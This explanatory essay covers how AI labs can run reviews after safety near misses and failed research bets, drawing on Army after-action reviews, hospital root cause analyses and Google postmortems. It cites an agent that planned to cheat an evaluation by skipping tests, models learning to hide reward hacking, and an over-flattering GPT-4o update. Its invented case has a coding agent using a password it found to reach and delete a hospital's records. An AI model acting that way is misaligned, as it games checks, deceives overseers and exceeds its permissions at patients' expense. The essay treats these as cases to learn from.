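# How AI Labs Can Learn from Safety Near Misses and Failed Research Bets

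## Near misses, failed bets and the reviews that follow them

Organizations that do dangerous or uncertain work often review it afterwards to learn what happened and what they should change. Armies hold after-action reviews, hospitals carry out root cause analyses, and software companies write postmortems. AI companies face the same task after safety events, such as the incidents several of them disclosed in 2026, and when research projects fail after months of work.

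### How labs train and test models

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Developers then shape its behavior with feedback and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Many of these tasks take place in training environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a software project with tests that the model's changes must pass. If a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking, training may strengthen that behavior too. Labs also run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. They run risky ones in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching other systems. Monitors, which are programs and often models themselves,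 read what the model does and flag anything suspicious. Much of this concerns agents, which are models that act on their own through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents leave an unusually full record because many write out their reasoning before they act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. The paper also cites a finding that penalizing a model for reasoning about reward hacking can teach it to hide the behavior, which limits the value of such records.

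### Near misses, incidents and accidents

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or because a last safeguard held. An incident is an event in which a system did something unintended that caused harm or crossed a boundary its developers had set. An accident is an event that ends in serious harm. *§ 830.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an aircraft accident more exactly, as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between when the first person boards to fly and when everyone has left.

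Little may separate the three, as in this hypothetical case. A lab asks a coding agent to free up space on a test server. The agent finds a password that an engineer left in a configuration file and tries it on a second machine, which holds a hospital's live appointment records.

- The password expired the night before. The login fails, and the agent goes back to the test server and finishes the job. This is a near miss, and its only trace is one line in a log.
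- The password works, and the agent deletes the records to save space. An engineer notices within ten minutes and restores them from a backup before any patient is affected. This is an incident, because the agent entered a machine it had no permission to use.
- The password works, the agent deletes the records, and the backup turns out to have been failing for weeks. A patient misses an urgent treatment and dies. This is an accident.

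The agent behaved in the same way each time. The outcomes differed because of an expiry date and a backup, which have nothing to do with the model. A lab can therefore learn as much about its agent's dispositions from the failed login as from the death. Close calls also give the lab more chances to learn. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to hospital investigations, puts them at 10 to 300 times as frequent as the harmful events they precede.

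These categories are not clearly separated. One could argue that the agent did something wrong as soon as it tried a password nobody had given it, and the second outcome is also a near miss if the harm being considered is a patient's death. Aviation has a middle category for such events, the "serious incident". The Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Definition of aviation accident, serious incident and incident* lists as one example a runway incursion in which two aircraft narrowly avoid a collision.

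AI has no settled vocabulary for these events yet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents. It describes how a hazard (a flaw in the system) meets an outside situation that exposes it, resulting in either a near miss or a harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, requires actual harm for an incident and classes near misses as "AI hazards". Under the first definition, all three outcomes in the invented case are incidents. Under the OECD's, the failed login is a hazard and the death is an incident, while the ten-minute deletion depends on whether a brief loss of records counts as harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Two companies using different definitions could therefore report very different numbers of incidents for the same events.

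### Research bets

A research bet is a decision to put people and computing power into a research direction whose success is uncertain. For example, a lab might spend half a year on a new training method or a technique for reading a model's internal workings.

Many good research bets are more likely to fail than succeed. Suppose a direction has a one-in-five chance of working and would repay ten times its cost. Each dollar spent returns two on average, so the lab should take the bet even though it will probably lose. If the lab funds five such directions and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three, even if nobody makes an error.

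A mistake is a fault in the decision or the work, judged by what people knew or could easily have found out at the time. Examples include skipping a quick pilot experiment and continuing for months after the evidence turns against the idea. Some bets succeed despite such mistakes. A disappointing result can also be ambiguous, since a bug in the code may make a sound idea produce the same flat graph as a bad one.

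Two biases make it hard to tell a failed bet from a mistake. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Hindsight bias is overestimating how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Both make a reasonable decision look foolish when a bet fails. Outcome bias also makes a dangerous decision look acceptable after a near miss, because no harm resulted.

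### Three kinds of review

The after-action review, also called a debrief, is a structured discussion held soon after a task. It began in the US Army in the mid-1970s. Before then, as Morrison and Meliza (1999) recount in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, umpires decided who had won a mock battle from factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, and the senior umpire then lectured the troops. The soldiers resented the criticism and often did not believe the verdict. In 1973 the Army began introducing a training system with telescopes on the rifles and numbers on the helmets, so that a soldier could show he had an opponent in his sights by reporting the opponent's number. This gave participants facts to argue from, and in early trials of such systems they gathered unprompted to work out what had happened. The Army had a model for the group format in S. L. A. Marshall,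 a historian who had interviewed whole groups of soldiers straight after combat in the Second World War.

An after-action review follows four questions, which Garvin (2000) sets out in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*: what the group meant to do, what happened, why, and what the group will do next time. Army guidelines allot a quarter of the time to the first two questions combined, a quarter to the third, and half to the fourth. Everyone in a squad or platoon attends, and a platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013). In large exercises, an experienced soldier from outside the unit who has followed it throughout leads the discussion. The group ends with two lists, one of things to keep doing and one of things to improve. Mistakes that soldiers admit stay out of their personnel evaluations.

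Garvin's best example comes from the Army's operation in Haiti, where units searching towns for guns found few at first. In one review, soldiers remarked that local people were afraid of the military police's German shepherds, so in the next town they put the dogs in front, and cooperation improved. After a later review, one unit put a woman in command because no women had come forward in the earlier sweeps. After a third, the soldiers went from house to house instead of stopping people in the street. They collected more guns. The method suits work of this kind, where a unit repeats a task within days and can see whether a change has helped, but many other organizations have to wait longer to find out.

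Root cause analysis is a formal investigation that works back from an event to the conditions that produced it. The National Patient Safety Foundation concedes that the name is misleading, because an event in a hospital seldom has a single root. The Foundation recommends starting within 72 hours of recognizing that a review is needed, and notes that several organizations require it to be finished within 30 to 45 days. The team has four to six people, including an expert on the process and someone who does not know it at all. The team interviews the staff who were involved in the event but does not include them, on the grounds that they may feel guilty, may steer the inquiry away from their own part, and make it hard for others to ask blunt questions. It produces a diagram of the sequence of events, a set of statements about causes, and a list of corrective actions.

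A corrective action is a change made because of a review, and the Foundation grades these actions by strength. Strong actions change the system so that safety depends less on people's memory. For example, a hospital might buy tubing that physically cannot connect to the wrong device. Weak actions, such as training, warning labels and new written policies, rely on people to take more care. In the invented case, a memo telling engineers not to leave passwords in files would be a weak action, while cutting the network connection between test servers and live ones would be a strong one.

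A postmortem is a written analysis of an incident or a failed project. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists the usual contents for a software failure: what happened, what it affected, how engineers responded, the causes, and the follow-up actions. Teams decide beforehand which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are any loss of data, an outage that users can see, and a failure of monitoring, which usually means a person found the problem by hand. After senior engineers check the draft, the team circulates it widely and files it in a collection of past incidents.

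In a later chapter under the same title, Google describes a real incident. A program for retiring old machines received an empty list, and a bug made it treat the list as no restriction. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type around the world. Few users noticed, because Google's data centers had enough spare capacity to take the traffic. The company circulated its postmortem less than a week after closing the incident. Each action in it had an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state. Google's format also has a section on where the team got lucky, where a near miss can be recorded even if the postmortem is about something else. Google credits the actions from this postmortem with making a similar failure three years later much smaller.

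The three formats differ in how they involve the people who were there. The Army includes them in the discussion, Google wants them to help write the review, and the hospital guide keeps them off the review team. These people know the most about the event, but they also have the most to lose from an honest account.

### The seven steps of learning

An event changes what an organization does later only if people notice it, report it, analyze it, choose a change, carry it out, check that it worked, and pass it on. A good discussion or a well-written document covers only some of these steps.

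1. Notice. Somebody, or some monitor, has to see that something happened. The failed login in the invented case is one line among thousands, and nobody has a reason to look for it, because the agent finished its job.
2. Report. Whoever saw it has to tell someone who can look into it. Macrae (2007), in *Analyzing Near-Miss Events*, studied airlines that require pilots and engineers to report any error or mishap with possible safety implications. Each of the two large airlines in his study handled about 8,000 reports a year.
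3. Analyze. Investigators have to work out which reports matter and what lay behind them. With AI agents the causes may lie in the training data, the learning method, the standing instructions that developers give the model, the software around it, its tools, or the task itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and, as Ezell and colleagues relate, the company concluded that several changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.
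4. Choose a change. Reviewers have to pick an action that addresses the causes they found, and somebody with authority has to approve it. The National Patient Safety Foundation would have the chief executive accept or reject each one, and give reasons for a rejection.
5. Carry it out. The Foundation advises giving each action to one named person with a deadline, since a committee dilutes responsibility. The investigators often cannot do it themselves: those Macrae observed had no power to order anyone to change anything.
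6. Check that it worked. This takes two measurements. If a hospital installs technology to get staff to clean their hands, it can watch 100 encounters with patients to see whether they do, but only the infection rate will show whether patients are safer. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an association of hospital risk managers, calls for a follow-up meeting within 60 days and for audits to confirm that the change has lasted 12 to 18 months.
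7. Pass it on. People who were not there, including those who join later, have to learn of the event and the change. Airline investigators send newsletters to front-line staff. The Army's current manual, which the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) describes, has a chapter on follow-up that covers retraining, revised procedures and the sharing of lessons.

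Each step depends on the one before it, so moderate reliability at each step makes the whole process unreliable. If each of the seven steps succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would succeed only 48 percent of the time. The same steps apply to a failed research bet, but the first is harder because nothing alerts people when a research direction gradually stalls.

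People who study reviews disagree about how often organizations complete all seven steps and who should be in charge of them. Some think reviews improve performance when they are prompt and clearly structured. Others think most reviews leave the organization unchanged, because the work tends to stop at a report or a weak corrective action. A third group thinks companies cannot reliably investigate themselves, and that learning from their failures requires outside investigators and mandatory reporting.

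## The case that well-run reviews improve performance

Most of the evidence that reviews work comes from training experiments. Researchers typically have people attempt a task several times and hold a review after each attempt, then compare their scores with those of people who practiced without reviews. The groups that held reviews usually do better, by a wide margin given that a review takes about 20 minutes.

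Supporters of reviews accept that many fail in practice. In CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It*, a manufacturing executive reads the review of a project that had already stumbled twice and realizes with horror that the team has just "discovered" the same mistakes again. Supporters attribute such cases to poor execution, especially treating the review as a single meeting or report instead of a continuing process. That defense would be circular if a review counted as well run only when it worked, but the research defines a proper review in advance.

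### What the two meta-analyses measured

The most quoted figure comes from a 2013 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by the organizational psychologists Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli. They counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, the purpose was improvement rather than appraisal, the discussion covered specific events, and it drew on more than one source, such as several people's memories or a video. A manager telling a team what it did wrong would not qualify. They found 46 samples, totaling 2,136 individuals or teams. Debriefs lasted 18 minutes on average, and there were about three per study on average.

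The debriefed groups scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups. This measure, written *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. In 29 of the samples, the comparison was with the same people's earlier performance, so practice alone might have raised their scores. But the effect was slightly larger in the 17 samples with a separate control group (0.72) than in those 29 (0.63), so practice does not seem to explain the result.

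*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an overall effect of *d* = 0.79. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reviewed participant does better than about 79 percent of unreviewed participants. The two groups still overlap a lot, and a randomly chosen reviewed participant would outscore a randomly chosen unreviewed one about 71 percent of the time.

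Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also expressed their result as a 25 percent improvement, and other writers have repeated that figure. Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018), for instance, write in *Debriefs* that good debriefs can improve team effectiveness by 25 percent. The figure is a shift in percentile, not a 25 percent increase in output, such as finishing five jobs a day instead of four. On a bell curve, a score 0.67 standard deviations above the average falls at the 75th percentile, 25 points above the 50th. The other percentages in the meta-analysis come from the same conversion, which turns an effect of 0.54 into 21 percent and one of 1.20 into 38 percent.

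The same effect size means a larger improvement when people's performance varies more to begin with. Suppose engineers in a drill take 40 minutes on average to cut off a runaway agent. If their times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations saves less than 3 minutes, or about 7 percent. If the standard deviation is 20 minutes, the same effect saves about 13 minutes, or about a third. To estimate how much time reviews would save, a lab has to measure how much its own teams' times vary.

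Both headline figures are probably too high as estimates of performance. Three studies in the 2013 analysis reported effects between 2.8 and 4.7, and without them the average falls to 0.54. The average was 1.07 in studies that relied on people's ratings and 0.58 in those with objective measures. Keiser and Arthur's figure combines several kinds of outcome. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, these include satisfaction and confidence as well as knowledge, teamwork and task performance. For performance itself, an effect of 0.5 to 0.6 is a more reasonable expectation, which is still a good result for an 18-minute review.

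### Which features matter

Both meta-analyses found that a review works better when it matches what it is meant to improve. If the aim is better teamwork, the whole team should attend and discuss how it worked together. In the 2013 analysis, team debriefs of this kind had an effect of 1.20 on team performance, but only 0.41 on individual members' performance. Most of that gap comes from two of the three extreme studies. Without them, the effect on team performance is 0.55.

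The two analyses differ on who should lead a review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two of their samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur had more studies, and in the best combinations they found, participants led the review themselves, both when a team reviewed its teamwork and when the group had an objective record of the event. QIC-WD reports that expert-led reviews did better for individuals working on their own performance.

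The two analyses also disagree about recordings. The 2013 analysis found almost no difference between debriefs with video or similar aids (0.66) and those without (0.62), whereas Keiser and Arthur found that objective records helped consistently. Structure mattered in the military but not in healthcare. Keiser and Arthur conclude that these features work in combination and that nobody yet understands the combinations well. Their second pooled analysis, *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* (Keiser and Arthur, 2022), examined which kinds of task and training strengthen or weaken the effect.

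If recordings do help, AI labs are well placed to benefit, because they can replay an agent's actions line by line. Few existing studies tested anything similar. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser) covered 91 studies and found that the technology was mostly used to run the task itself, as a flight simulator does.

### Reviewing successes as well as failures

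*After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) tested whether reviews should cover successes as well as failures. The participants were 98 soldiers on a navigation course in an elite Israeli army unit. Each soldier memorized a route, then walked it alone without a map, trying to reach about five points as fast as he could. Afterwards he spent about 15 minutes reviewing the exercise with a commander. In one company, the commanders asked only about what had gone wrong, which was the unit's normal practice. In the other, they also asked which decisions had led to success.

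Over three exercises in the second week of the course, the company that reviewed only failures improved from 54 points to 71. The company that reviewed both failures and successes improved from 46 to 76, although the exercises grew harder each day.

This result should be treated with caution for several reasons. The army assigned whole companies to each method, so any other difference between the two companies could explain the gap. The company that improved more started lower, so it had more room to improve. The difference in trend is of borderline statistical significance. Ellis and Davidi report *p* = .05, but their test statistic gives a p-value of about .055. Davidi also sat in on every review, knowing what the study predicted. The army refused to have a group without reviews, so the study cannot show that either kind of review is better than none.

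The interviews are more convincing. Ellis and Davidi asked ten soldiers from each company to explain one success and one failure, and counted the causes they named. At first, soldiers in both companies gave about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. A week later, soldiers who had reviewed both successes and failures gave 7.3 causes for a success, while those who had reviewed only failures still gave 4. Two months later, the second company began reviewing successes too, and its soldiers then gave 7.1 causes for a success. The new explanations dealt more with planning and study, which a soldier can change, and less with how he had felt that day.

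People seldom ask why something went well, so a success that depended on luck can pass for a sound method. Ellis and Davidi point out that a careful review may show people that they succeeded by accident. A lab that reviewed only failed runs would miss the agent whose stolen password had expired the night before, because that agent finished its job. *Open-access healthcare debriefing videos need to incorporate more Safety-II learnings* (2025) similarly recommends that hospitals use Safety-II, an approach in which staff study routine cases as well as disasters.

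### Why a review might help

Ellis and Davidi propose three mechanisms. The first is self-explanation. People who have to explain why they did something form if-then rules they can use next time. Ellis and Davidi cite a summary of 19 studies in which giving detailed explanations correlated with achievement more strongly than receiving them did. That would help explain why soldiers got so little from the lectures that umpires once gave after mock battles. The second is checking, since each person has to consider what the others saw, even if they then reject it. The third is feedback on the process. A navigator can see from his score that he missed a point, but in a review he can learn that he went wrong at a particular bend because he had not studied that part of the route.

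Group reviews may also improve performance through social pressure. Ron, Lipshitz and Popper (2006), in *How organizations learn*, studied the reviews that Israeli F-16 pilots hold after each flight. In these reviews, the pilots corrected errors and compared themselves with one another, and newcomers learned the squadron's standards.

The same processes can go wrong. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief can reinforce a false account of the event, spread responsibility so widely that nobody acts, and lead to groupthink. For example, if a senior researcher opens by blaming a misconfigured server, others may adjust their memories to fit. Reviewing the logs first makes this less likely. Psychological safety, the shared belief that people won't be punished for admitting errors, should also help, because people who expect blame hold back what they know.

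### Surgical teams

The studies so far measured scores on exercises, but the US Veterans Health Administration tried reviews during real surgery. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) covers 182,409 operations at 108 of its hospitals. Staff at 74 of them had gone through a training program. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to hold a briefing with a checklist before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. Coaches called each hospital every quarter for a year.

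Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 percent at the trained hospitals and by 7 percent at the 34 hospitals not yet trained, though the 7 percent drop could have been due to chance. When the researchers compared hospitals with similar starting points, the decline was about 50 percent greater in the trained group. Each additional quarter in the program was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. Hospitals that reported more briefings and debriefings also had larger declines.

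The percentages look less impressive beside the death rates. Deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 at the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 at the others. The program may have saved lives, or the hospitals with the worse records may simply have moved back toward the average. Matching hospitals on their starting points reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the order in which they joined depended on their schedules and readiness rather than on chance. A hospital that is ready for training may already be improving for other reasons.

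It is also hard to say how much of any benefit came from the debriefings, so the study is weak evidence for review alone, though it is good evidence for a package of training, planning and review. Neily and colleagues think the briefing before the operation was a key part, because it gave the team a last chance to catch a problem. During these briefings, some teams discovered that a patient was taking blood thinners. The debriefings led to smaller changes, such as repairing broken instruments and ordering spare sets.

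### Whether the gains last and reach rare events

Most studies test people soon after training, on the task they have just practiced. A serious incident at an AI lab may come months after the last review and involve a different model.

The few studies with longer follow-ups have found little benefit. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022) had students practice escaping from a burning office building in a computer simulation, and randomly assigned them to either a ten-minute review or an unrelated reading task after each session. About 12 weeks later, 84 of them came back and tried to escape from a burning hotel. The reviews made no significant difference to how much the students had forgotten or how quickly they relearned. The paper also describes an earlier randomized trial in which anesthetists' scores were 3.5 percent higher six to nine months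 after one simulated emergency and a review, while the control group did not improve.

The fire experiment is a poor test of whether gains last, because its reviews produced no clear gain. The reviewed students were 179 points ahead of the others before their first review and 114 points ahead in the last practice session, on a task where scores had a standard deviation of about 500. Yet after that session they rated their own understanding about one standard deviation higher than the other students did. A lab that judges its reviews by asking staff whether they found them useful could also mistake confidence for improvement.

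The best test so far in rare, real-life emergencies is a trial in 18 children's intensive care units. *Improving Outcomes After Pediatric Cardiac Arrest (ICU-RESUS)*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes a program that combined bedside resuscitation practice with structured debriefings of actual cardiac arrests. Units started the program in random order. Physician's Weekly reports that each unit held 48 practice sessions and one debriefing a month, and that 526 patients were treated under the program and 548 under usual care. The program did not significantly increase the share of children who survived with good brain function.

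An earlier study had linked debriefing after cardiac arrest to better survival, and *Enhancing your practice* (2024), an article for radiologists, still cites it as a prominent example. The randomized trial deserves more weight, though staff may still have learned from its debriefings. A child's survival depends on the illness as well as the resuscitation, so any improvement by staff might not have raised survival enough for the trial to detect. But hospitals hold these debriefings to save patients, and the best trial found no clear benefit to survival.

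Newer work has not filled the gap. In *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting*, Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had anesthesia teams at a Swiss hospital use a debriefing app between two real procedures and rated their teamwork in each. The pilot compared each team with itself, so any improvement could have come from practice or from knowing they were being watched.

### Which work at AI labs resembles the studied tasks

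Incident drills are the closest match. A security team might simulate an agent leaving its sandbox and time how long on-call engineers take to notice, cut its network access, cancel its passwords and warn the owner of the affected system. The task repeats, the right answer is known, and the team gets its result within the hour. The people in the review can also change what they do next time without asking permission.

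Repeated evaluation runs are fairly similar to drills. A team that tests every new model has to set up the sandbox, check that it has no route to the internet, start the run and read the results each time. The team can review each run and count the errors in the next. The feedback is less complete than in a drill, because a hole in the sandbox that no agent has used may go unnoticed for months.

A real incident with a new model is a poor match for the tasks in these experiments, because the next model may behave differently and the people who attended the review may have moved to other work. In most of the experiments, the people who reviewed the task also applied the lesson. Of the seven steps, the researchers handled noticing and reporting, and nobody had to pass the lesson on. At a lab, the team that finds a flaw in the training environments may need another team to fix it, and a good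 discussion does not guarantee that the flaw will be fixed. Research bets resemble the studied tasks even less, since a team may wait half a year for a result and never try the same idea again.

Reviews of routine work could still help prevent rare events if those events share causes with everyday problems. Deaths in the veterans' hospitals were uncommon, but the debriefings fixed common problems such as broken instruments and missing equipment. The equivalents at a lab might be passwords left in files, wrong network settings and alerts that nobody reads. A lab can find and fix these after ordinary runs, before an agent exploits one. Such reviews would help much less against a kind of behavior that no earlier model had shown.

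Labs could test much of this themselves. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.67, an experiment needs about 35 teams with reviews and 35 without. A lab with a handful of serious incidents a year could never reach those numbers with real events, but a large lab, or several labs together, could reach them with drills. Repeating the drill with the same teams three months later, using a different model and fault, would also show whether the benefit lasts and carries over to new situations.

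## The case that most reviews leave the organization unchanged

Hospital investigators, unlike participants in most training experiments, usually need someone else to act on their findings. Critics of reviews, most of whom study patient safety, think the process tends to fail at that step. They say investigators recommend minor changes, the organization makes some of them, and hardly anyone checks whether the danger has gone.

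*Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine* (Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost, 2008) opens with the example of a nurse who connected a supply of anesthetic and narcotic to a patient's vein instead of to the catheter leading into the space around the spinal cord. The mistake could have killed the patient. The hospital's investigators found flaws in the catheter's design, but they thought fixing them was beyond their scope, so they recommended retraining staff. The same mistake kept happening elsewhere. Between 1999 and 2007, the US Pharmacopeia, which collected reports of medication errors, received 1,600 reports of it.

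Hospital investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Wu and colleagues think hospitals don't go on to ask whether the risk has gone down.

### Why investigations end in weak recommendations

Many organizations look for a single root cause of an event. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) argues that the method's name encourages this. So do techniques such as the "five whys", in which investigators ask why something happened, then why that happened, and so on. In the invented case of the agent that deleted a hospital's appointment records, they might find that the agent could delete the records because it had a working password, that it had the password because an engineer had left it in a file, and that the engineer had done so because they were in a hurry. Each answer is true, but together they miss the network connection between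 the test server and the live one, and whatever in the agent's training led it to try a password nobody had given it.

This weakness matters most for rare events with many interacting causes. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in mental health services, reports the objection that root cause analysis is poorly suited to suicides because they are events of this kind. The first serious incident with a new AI model is likely to have the same features.

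Investigators may also stop once they find someone who broke a rule. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined 214 investigations at Hong Kong's public hospitals. The most common cause in the reports, at 30 percent, was that staff had violated a policy. Yet many of these reports described people who had forgotten a step or had not been aware of the situation. Reminding staff to follow the policy does little to prevent the next lapse, because someone who forgets a step has not chosen to skip it.

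Workplace politics can push investigators in the same direction. Hospital investigators usually work for the hospital, have only weeks to finish, and must keep working with the people they interview. Peerally and colleagues think such teams may settle on a cause that suits everyone and leave out problems the organization cannot easily fix. Many hospitals also used these analyses mainly to satisfy accreditation requirements, according to PSNet, a US government patient safety website, and a finished report is enough for that purpose.

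Peerally and colleagues describe a case in which a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. Staff noticed soon afterwards, and the surgeon replaced it safely. The investigators found that the presence of a second lens in the operating room was a cause of the error and that the double check had failed. Their plan included a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training program, better documentation and a poster about double checks. None of these measures kept a second lens out of the room. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens into another patient, this time after picking it personally.

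Some causes are outside the organization's control. More than 6,000 US hospitals used the type of pump in the catheter case, and Wu and colleagues argue that changing the device would work better than retraining the staff of every hospital. But that would require pooling the reports and persuading the manufacturers, which no single hospital could do. An AI lab would face the same difficulty if the flaw were in a test environment built by a contractor.

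### Counting reports instead of acting on them

Macrae (2016), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation's safety system. Aviation had investigated serious accidents for decades before it developed reporting systems, and its reports are meant to prompt investigations. Early advocates of hospital reporting hoped for the same, and used the example of an "orange wire", a faulty part whose discovery in one type of aircraft leads the whole industry to act. According to Macrae, hospitals built databases instead and treated a growing number of reports as progress.

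The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. It may fall because there are fewer events, or because staff have got used to a problem or are tired of reporting it. Many reports also contain little that is new. Patient falls, for example, made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national reporting system. An AI lab could make the same mistake by judging safety from the number of monitor alerts, which depends on how sensitive the monitor is and how many agents are running. Instead of counting reports, Macrae proposes making managers account for what they have improved after each investigation.

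Some researchers think Macrae underrates the data. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a letter replying to him, comes from a group that had analyzed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for learning from them. The group agrees with him that collecting more reports is not a worthwhile goal in itself.

A hospital also does not need to investigate every event. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) followed 20 departmental committees at a French hospital for a year. The committees reviewed 1,707 events, analyzed 91 of them (about 5 percent) in depth and chose 206 corrective actions. Investigating so few may be sensible if the committees pick the right ones.

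It is worrying when an organization does not know what happens to incidents that get no root cause analysis. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that incident reports at veterans' hospitals rose by 7 percent between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, while completed root cause analyses fell by 18 percent. It told the Department of Veterans Affairs to find out what the hospitals were doing instead. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software and Shortcomings*, a survey of healthcare workers, found that their most common complaint about how hospitals handled reports was that the reports rarely led to concrete change.

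### How the strength scale works

The US Department of Veterans Affairs grades corrective actions as weak, medium or strong, and researchers in other countries have adopted its scale. Like the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide, the scale rates actions as stronger the less they rely on people's memory. Even double checks count as weak. Medium actions, such as checklists, better software and extra staff, improve the system but still need people to cooperate.

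One kind of strong action is a forcing function, which blocks the next step until a required condition is met. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. The table gives a hospital example of each grade and two invented examples from an AI lab.

| Strength | In a hospital | After an agent gets out of its sandbox | After a failing research project runs on too long |
|---|---|---|---|
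| Weak | Retrain the staff | Remind engineers to check the network settings before each run | Ask team leaders to stop failing projects sooner |
| Medium | Introduce a checklist | Add software that alerts an engineer to unexpected outside connections | Have researchers from another team review the project after three months |
| Strong | Buy tubing that does not fit the wrong device | Make the launch program refuse to start if the sandbox can reach the internet | Make the computing budget expire unless the project reaches a result the team set in advance |

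The scale is a prediction about what will work, based largely on experience in engineering, and there is little direct evidence for it in hospitals. In *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events*, Mills, Neily and colleagues studied 254 reports on medication errors at US veterans' hospitals and asked the hospitals' safety managers how well each action had worked. They analyzed 560 actions that the hospitals had fully carried out and measured. Better equipment and software were associated with higher ratings, and training with lower ones, as the scale predicts. But the correlations were only about 0.1, so the type of action explained about 1 percent of the variation in the ratings. The managers were also judging their own hospitals' work.

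A strong action can also create new dangers, a problem Peerally and colleagues call risk migration. If a lab disconnects all its test environments from the internet, engineers who need a connection might run their tests on a less protected machine. The lab would have to check for that before counting the change as a success.

### How often hospitals choose strong actions and carry them out

Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded the recommendations from all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious category of events in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8 percent were strong, 44 percent medium and 48 percent weak. In 72 percent of the investigations, the team made no strong recommendations.

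The results from Hong Kong were worse. Kwok and colleagues graded 2 percent of 760 recommendations as strong, 15 percent as medium and 82 percent as weak. Training and education alone made up 61 percent. Part of the difference from Victoria may come from the grading, because similar actions can receive different grades. For example, the Hong Kong study counted a revised policy as medium and a new one as weak. But strong actions were a small minority in both places.

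In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues sorted recommendations by type instead of strength. They studied 302 analyses from one large US hospital between 2001 and 2008, and found that only 106 led to any proposed solution. They excluded cases in which the hospital's team had decided that care met the standard and nothing needed to change. The 106 analyses contained 499 proposals. (The abstract gives 731, but the figures in the paper's table add up to 499.) Training made up 20 percent, process changes another 20 percent, and reminders of existing policy 15 percent. Changes to the physical environment or computer systems together made up about 9 percent. After one patient left surgery with a sponge inside them, the team concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective as written, and proposed re-emphasizing it at staff meetings.

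Hospitals carry out most of what their investigators recommend. Wu and colleagues cite two studies in which hospitals fully implemented 61 and 68 percent of recommendations, and Peerally and colleagues give a range of 45 to 70 percent. Managers studied by Mills and colleagues reported fully implementing 76 percent. Hospitals could do much better, but these figures suggest that investigators' choice of actions is a bigger problem than hospitals' failure to carry them out.

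Investigators in Victoria made about five recommendations per event, of which 8 percent were strong, or about 0.4 strong recommendations per investigation. If hospitals completed 70 percent of those, they would finish roughly one strong action for every three or four investigations. The true rate could be lower, because Mills and colleagues found that changes to equipment and computers were slightly harder to implement than other actions.

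Hospitals seldom check whether an action made patients safer. In the veterans' hospitals, 60 percent of the measures recorded only whether staff had carried out the action. Another 12 percent tracked changes in staff behavior, and 23 percent tracked the effect on patients. A lab would repeat this mistake if it closed a case as soon as a new monitor was running. To learn whether the monitor works, engineers would have to replay the original behavior and see whether the monitor detects it.

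### Whether harm falls

Critics have good evidence that investigators often choose weak actions and that hospitals rarely measure the results. Their evidence that reviews fail to reduce harm is much weaker, mostly because few researchers have tested this properly.

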